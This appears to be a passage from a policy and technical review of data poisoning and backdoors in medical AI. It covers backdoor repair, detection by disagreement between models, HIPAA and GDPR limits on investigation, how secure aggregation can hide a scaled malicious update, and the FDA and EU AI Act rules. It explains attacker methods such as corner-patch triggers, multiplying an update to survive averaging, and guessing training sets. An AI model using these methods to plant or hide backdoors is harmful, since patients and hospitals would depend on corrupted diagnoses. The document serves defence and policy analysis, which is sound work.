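Repairing a model to remove a backdoor can make it much less accurate on some classes, even when its overall accuracy improves. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from CIFAR-100, a public set of photographs in 100 classes. The repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 percentage points in each of three repetitions.

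A model's accuracy on a disease that makes up 1% of the test records can fall by 25 points while its overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points, which a small gain on other records would cancel. The losses also affected classes the attacker had not chosen, and different repairs damaged different classes. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst loss in any class, along with the other large ones. If a hospital has 20 test cases of a disease, a 25-point loss is five extra mistakes, so even a separate score for that disease could be hard to interpret.

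A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Song and colleagues cite studies in which repaired models quickly relearned a backdoor or kept it in dormant form. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

The programme had more success finding backdoors. The best approach was to work backwards from the model to a pattern that changes its answers, although this takes a lot of computing. It can also find weaknesses that nobody planted, because ordinary models learn misleading shortcuts too.

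### Disagreement between models

A hospital could also run several independently built models and ask a doctor to review cases where their results differ. Abtahi and colleagues call this proposal MEDLEY. For X-rays, the hospital would compare the current model with its two previous versions and with other companies' products. For clinical advice, it would compare several general language models with specialised medical ones. Doctors would look for patterns, such as a new version whose results differ from those of the older versions mainly for one group of patients.

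Unlike partition aggregation, MEDLEY offers no limit on what an attacker can do. Abtahi and colleagues call it unvalidated and say nobody has assessed how much computing it needs or whether it would be practical in a clinic.

This method depends on the models having different weaknesses, but many clinical models learn from the same public data. For example, GatorTron and ClinicalBERT both trained on MIMIC-III. An older version of a model does not help if it trained on the same poisoned dataset as the new one.

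As a simplified example, suppose three models answer yes or no, each is right on about 90% of ordinary scans, and their mistakes are independent. Without any attack, they will disagree on about 27% of scans. If one model has a backdoor that works 90% of the time, they will disagree on about 91% of scans that carry the trigger, which a reviewer might well notice. If all three learned the backdoor from a shared dataset, they will disagree on only about 27% of those scans, the same as the normal rate. On about 73%, all three will give the attacker's answer, and their agreement could make a doctor more confident in it.

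Real models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult scans, so the ordinary rate of disagreement would probably be lower than 27%. Models with different designs might also learn a backdoor to different degrees. A hospital choosing models for this purpose should compare their training data and starting weights as well as their makers.

### How the methods compare

The entries for private records in every part and for disagreement are partly inferences, since neither method has been tested on poisoned clinical models.

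| Method | What the hospital must trust | Guarantee | Cost in accuracy | Cost in computing | Effect on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | The assignment of records to parts, and any shared starting model | A set number of changes cannot alter a given answer | Often large; grows with the number of parts | Training can be cheaper; predictions are slower | Each of 50 models sees about 20 of 1,000 |
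| Private records in every part | Every private record, and any shared starting model | The same, for changes to public records only | Probably smaller | About 40 times the training in the example | Small loss if most cases are private |
| Differential privacy | The training software and the starting model | Useful only for a few records | 2.0 to 7.6 points at most on film reviews | Clipping for every record; many models for the tighter limits | Likely to suffer most |
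| Removing odd words | The language model that judges them | None | About 2 points on film reviews | An extra check on every text | May delete unusual but genuine terms |
| Repair after training | Verified records similar to the original data | None | Often small overall; larger with unsuitable records | Usually less than training again | One class lost 24 to 26 points in one test |
| Disagreement between models | That the models do not share a poisoned source | None | None for each model | Several models to run; total cost unknown | Probably more false alarms |

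## Privacy law and security rules for training data

Privacy law can limit how a hospital investigates tampering with its training data. If a hospital suspects that someone altered 200 X-rays in its training set two years ago, its staff might have to link each scan to the patient's later diagnoses, ask partner hospitals whether they have seen the same pattern, and check the original files to find the altered scans. The law restricts who may open the records, who else may receive them and, in Europe, how long the hospital may keep them.

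Security rules are in tension with privacy law because they call for developers to look for tampering. But most official documents that mention poisoning are non-binding guidance, and the main binding rule does not yet apply to medical devices.

### The blind-spot argument

Abtahi and colleagues argue that two privacy laws, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), create blind spots that attackers can exploit. Their clearest example is an attacker who recruits fake patients. Each visit looks genuine, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. A hospital would need evidence of an attack to justify the comparison, but it could get that evidence only by making the comparison.

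They also write that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because of the compliance risk. They cite one 2019 article for this and give no figures.

Yet they concede that both laws allow hospitals to process data for health care operations and security, and they call the obstacles "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". This milder claim fits the laws better than the talk of a paradox.

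HIPAA's Privacy Rule lets a hospital use records without patients' permission for "health care operations," which include quality improvement, patient-safety work and audits to detect fraud. The rule doesn't mention poisoned training data, but searching for it would probably qualify as one of these operations. The hospital must still limit access to the minimum necessary. Abtahi and colleagues list ethics-board approval among the conditions, but that requirement applies to research, not to operations.

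HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic patient records from improper alteration, assess the risks to them, and regularly review system logs.

Privacy law makes it harder to compare records across hospitals. A hospital may generally share identifiable records for another hospital's quality work or fraud detection only if both have had a relationship with the patient. Hospitals can instead sign a written agreement to exchange a "limited data set", which omits names and other direct identifiers but keeps dates. This data might be enough to show that the same strange pattern of missing values appears at both hospitals.

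The GDPR requires a legal basis for using any personal data (Article 6) and a further exception for health data (Article 9). Consent is only one of the options in these articles, which also cover public tasks, the management of health services, and the safety of care and medical devices. Article 22 concerns decisions that software makes alone, so it is unlikely to apply if a filter flags an X-ray and a person decides whether to drop it from the training set. Abtahi and colleagues overstate the law when they say that these three articles require explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or other significant effects.

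"Legitimate interests", one suggested legal basis, is not open to public authorities carrying out their tasks. This could rule it out for many European public hospitals, which would need another basis, often in national law.

The GDPR's limit on retention may be the most serious problem. An organisation may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose of processing requires, though data used for research may be kept longer. A hospital usually has to keep medical records for years, but a developer might delete the copy prepared for training as soon as the model is finished. If someone discovered a backdoor two years later, investigators might have a list of file hashes but not the altered files.

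*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to let developers process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A bias check could uncover poisoning aimed at one group of patients. However, the permission does not cover a general search for backdoors, and deleting the data could destroy evidence of one.

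These obstacles mostly affect the private part of a training set. HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified data, so it does not limit how thoroughly a US hospital can search a collection such as ChestX-ray14. Users of MIMIC must promise not to re-identify patients, which could prevent them from checking a suspicious record against the patient's actual history, but they can still look for triggers and duplicates. Privacy rules therefore hinder the detection of attacks by insiders, fake patients and dishonest partners more than attacks by outsiders who alter public data.

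### How secure aggregation hides a harmful update

In federated learning, the weight changes that hospitals send to the central server can reveal patients' data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of these changes but not any single hospital's changes.

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If x_i is hospital i's true change to a weight and r_ij is the mask it shares with hospital j, it sends

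y_i = x_i + Σ r_ij (for j > i) − Σ r_ji (for j < i)

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum of the y values equals the sum of the x values. Suppose hospitals A and B share the mask 50, A and C share −31, and B and C share 17.

| Hospital | True change | Effect of masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50 − 31 | 21 |
| B | 3 | −50 + 17 | −30 |
| C | −20 | +31 − 17 | −6 |
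| Total | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Real systems use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the number a hospital sends looks random. Hospitals can also hold pieces of one another's secrets so the server can remove leftover masks if a hospital drops out.

This would have made the image-recovery attack by Chang and colleagues harder, because their server read each hospital's update separately. But it also prevents the server in the example from seeing that C's change is ten times as large as A's and points the other way. C may have unusual patients, or it may be planting a backdoor.

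If a server averages the updates of 20 hospitals, a dishonest hospital can multiply its own update by 20 so that it keeps its full strength after averaging. Defences that compare updates, or use the median instead of the average, normally need access to each update. If the central team can see only the combined model, a failed test on a trusted dataset can show that something went wrong but not which hospital caused it.

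Cryptographers have designed partial remedies. A hospital can prove that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update, and this check would block an update that had been multiplied by 20. A small update learned from a few poisoned records would still pass. Another option is to divide 50 hospitals into ten groups of five and compare the ten totals. A harmful update then stands out more, but each hospital's update is combined with only four others instead of 49, which gives it less privacy.

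Giving up secure aggregation wouldn't guarantee detection. In the study by Arazzi and colleagues, the FoolsGold defence could compare every participant's update, and it still gave the attacker's updates full weight. A project could keep secure aggregation and have each hospital store its updates and training records for an independent auditor to open if the model fails a test. The hospitals would need to agree to this in advance and keep both long enough for a failure to be discovered.

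The EU will have to consider these questions for the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data among its 27 member states. Abtahi and colleagues want the system's detailed rules, due by March 2027, to require aggregation methods that resist dishonest participants.

### What the rules say about poisoning

The table separates binding law from guidance. FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

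| Document | Binding? | Relevance to poisoning | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US device statute | Yes | General cybersecurity duties | In force |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | No | General security aims, such as authenticity | Final |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | No | Names poisoning and suggests controls | Still a draft in early October |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, once it applies | Requires measures against poisoning where appropriate | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
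| NIST taxonomy of attacks | No | Defines types of poisoning | 2025 edition, voluntary |

The FDA traditionally handled device cybersecurity through its general quality rules and guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Section 524B added specific duties for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must plan how to find and fix security flaws after sale, and must give the FDA a list of software components, but the statute does not require a list of training datasets.

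The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) directly addresses data poisoning. It suggests that device makers validate, authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies, and check files with cryptographic hashes. It also suggests adversarial training, which mainly defends against altered inputs to a finished model.

The draft calls for makers to explain their security testing, which should at least include feeding the device malformed inputs and trying to break into it. Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor, because the trigger can be a small white square in the corner of an X-ray. That X-ray is still a valid image file, and an attacker can submit it without breaking into the device.

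The conflict between privacy and inspection also appears in this draft. The draft lists secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation, among its defences against forged data. These methods protect patients' records from the other participants, but they also make false records harder to notice.

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version of the AI guidance as a lower priority. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance is already final, and the consultancy Blue Goat Cyber refers to a 2026 version.

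Even a draft can affect what companies have to do in practice. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoning. The firm says some of the questions concern products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. But a hospital that trains a model only for its own use doesn't normally make a marketing submission, so the FDA wouldn't ask it these questions.

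Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit than the US statute. It requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pretrained components. This covers both a poisoned X-ray archive and a tampered model that a hospital downloads. Abtahi and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't specifically require adversarial testing of medical devices. Article 15 does leave the choice of tests open, but it lists data poisoning as a threat. In the interview for Karolinska Institutet, Abtahi said the Act's requirements were directly relevant but would not solve the problem on their own.

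The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A type of system on the market before its date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Existing EU device law applies in the meantime, but its information-security requirements are more general.

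Article 15 may also apply less fully to medical devices than its wording suggests. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of its requirements would not apply to them directly. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the July amendment did not move the devices.

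The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give developers of high-risk systems the information they need, but it exempts suppliers that release components under open-source licences, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A hospital that downloads an open-source X-ray encoder may therefore have no right under this provision to be told what the encoder was trained on.

NIST's taxonomy, which imposes no duties, distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that targets particular cases or plants a backdoor. It also recommends using hashes to check training data downloaded from the web. Shared definitions could make security claims easier to compare, since researchers disagree even about what "black-box" means.

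### Whether to disclose training data

Current rules make some information about training data public and keep some confidential. The FDA draft recommends a public summary that gives the size and source of the development data but leaves out trade secrets. The AI Act's documentation for high-risk systems must describe where training data came from, but it goes to authorities and assessors, not the public. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

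Full disclosure of training sources is most useful after someone finds a problem. If researchers discovered altered scans in a public archive, hospitals would need to know which of their models had been trained on it. Disclosure would also let buyers see whether two products share a source before using one to check the other.

Attackers can also use a public list of training datasets to choose which ones to study. A list published after a model is trained doesn't help them poison that model, because they can't alter a copy the developer has already downloaded. It could help them poison the next version if the developer returns to the same sources for new data. It could also help immediately with evasion and membership inference, which don't require changing the training set.

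Secrecy can make attacks harder, as it did in the digit-recognition test by Suciu and colleagues. But in the warfarin experiments, surrogate data worked about as well for attackers as the real data. Only a few large public chest X-ray collections exist, so an attacker could also guess which ones a developer had used. If the attacker could query the model, they might confirm the guess with membership inference on the public images. Secrecy therefore offers little protection for a well-known dataset, and it prevents buyers from checking the training data.

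Under confidential disclosure, a developer would give the regulator the name, version and file hashes of each dataset, along with the number of examples of each diagnosis. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, the regulator could search these records and warn every affected company. This depends on the regulator having enough staff and complete records, and it would miss models that hospitals build for themselves. The records would also be valuable to anyone who stole them.

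Combining these options seems better than using any one alone. Developers could publish the names and versions of their datasets after training, and give the more sensitive details only to the regulator. For the hospital with the rare skin tumour, naming the public archive would give an attacker little information that they couldn't guess. But if the attacker could also read that most of the hospital's tumour images came from that archive, they would know exactly which images to alter before the next version.
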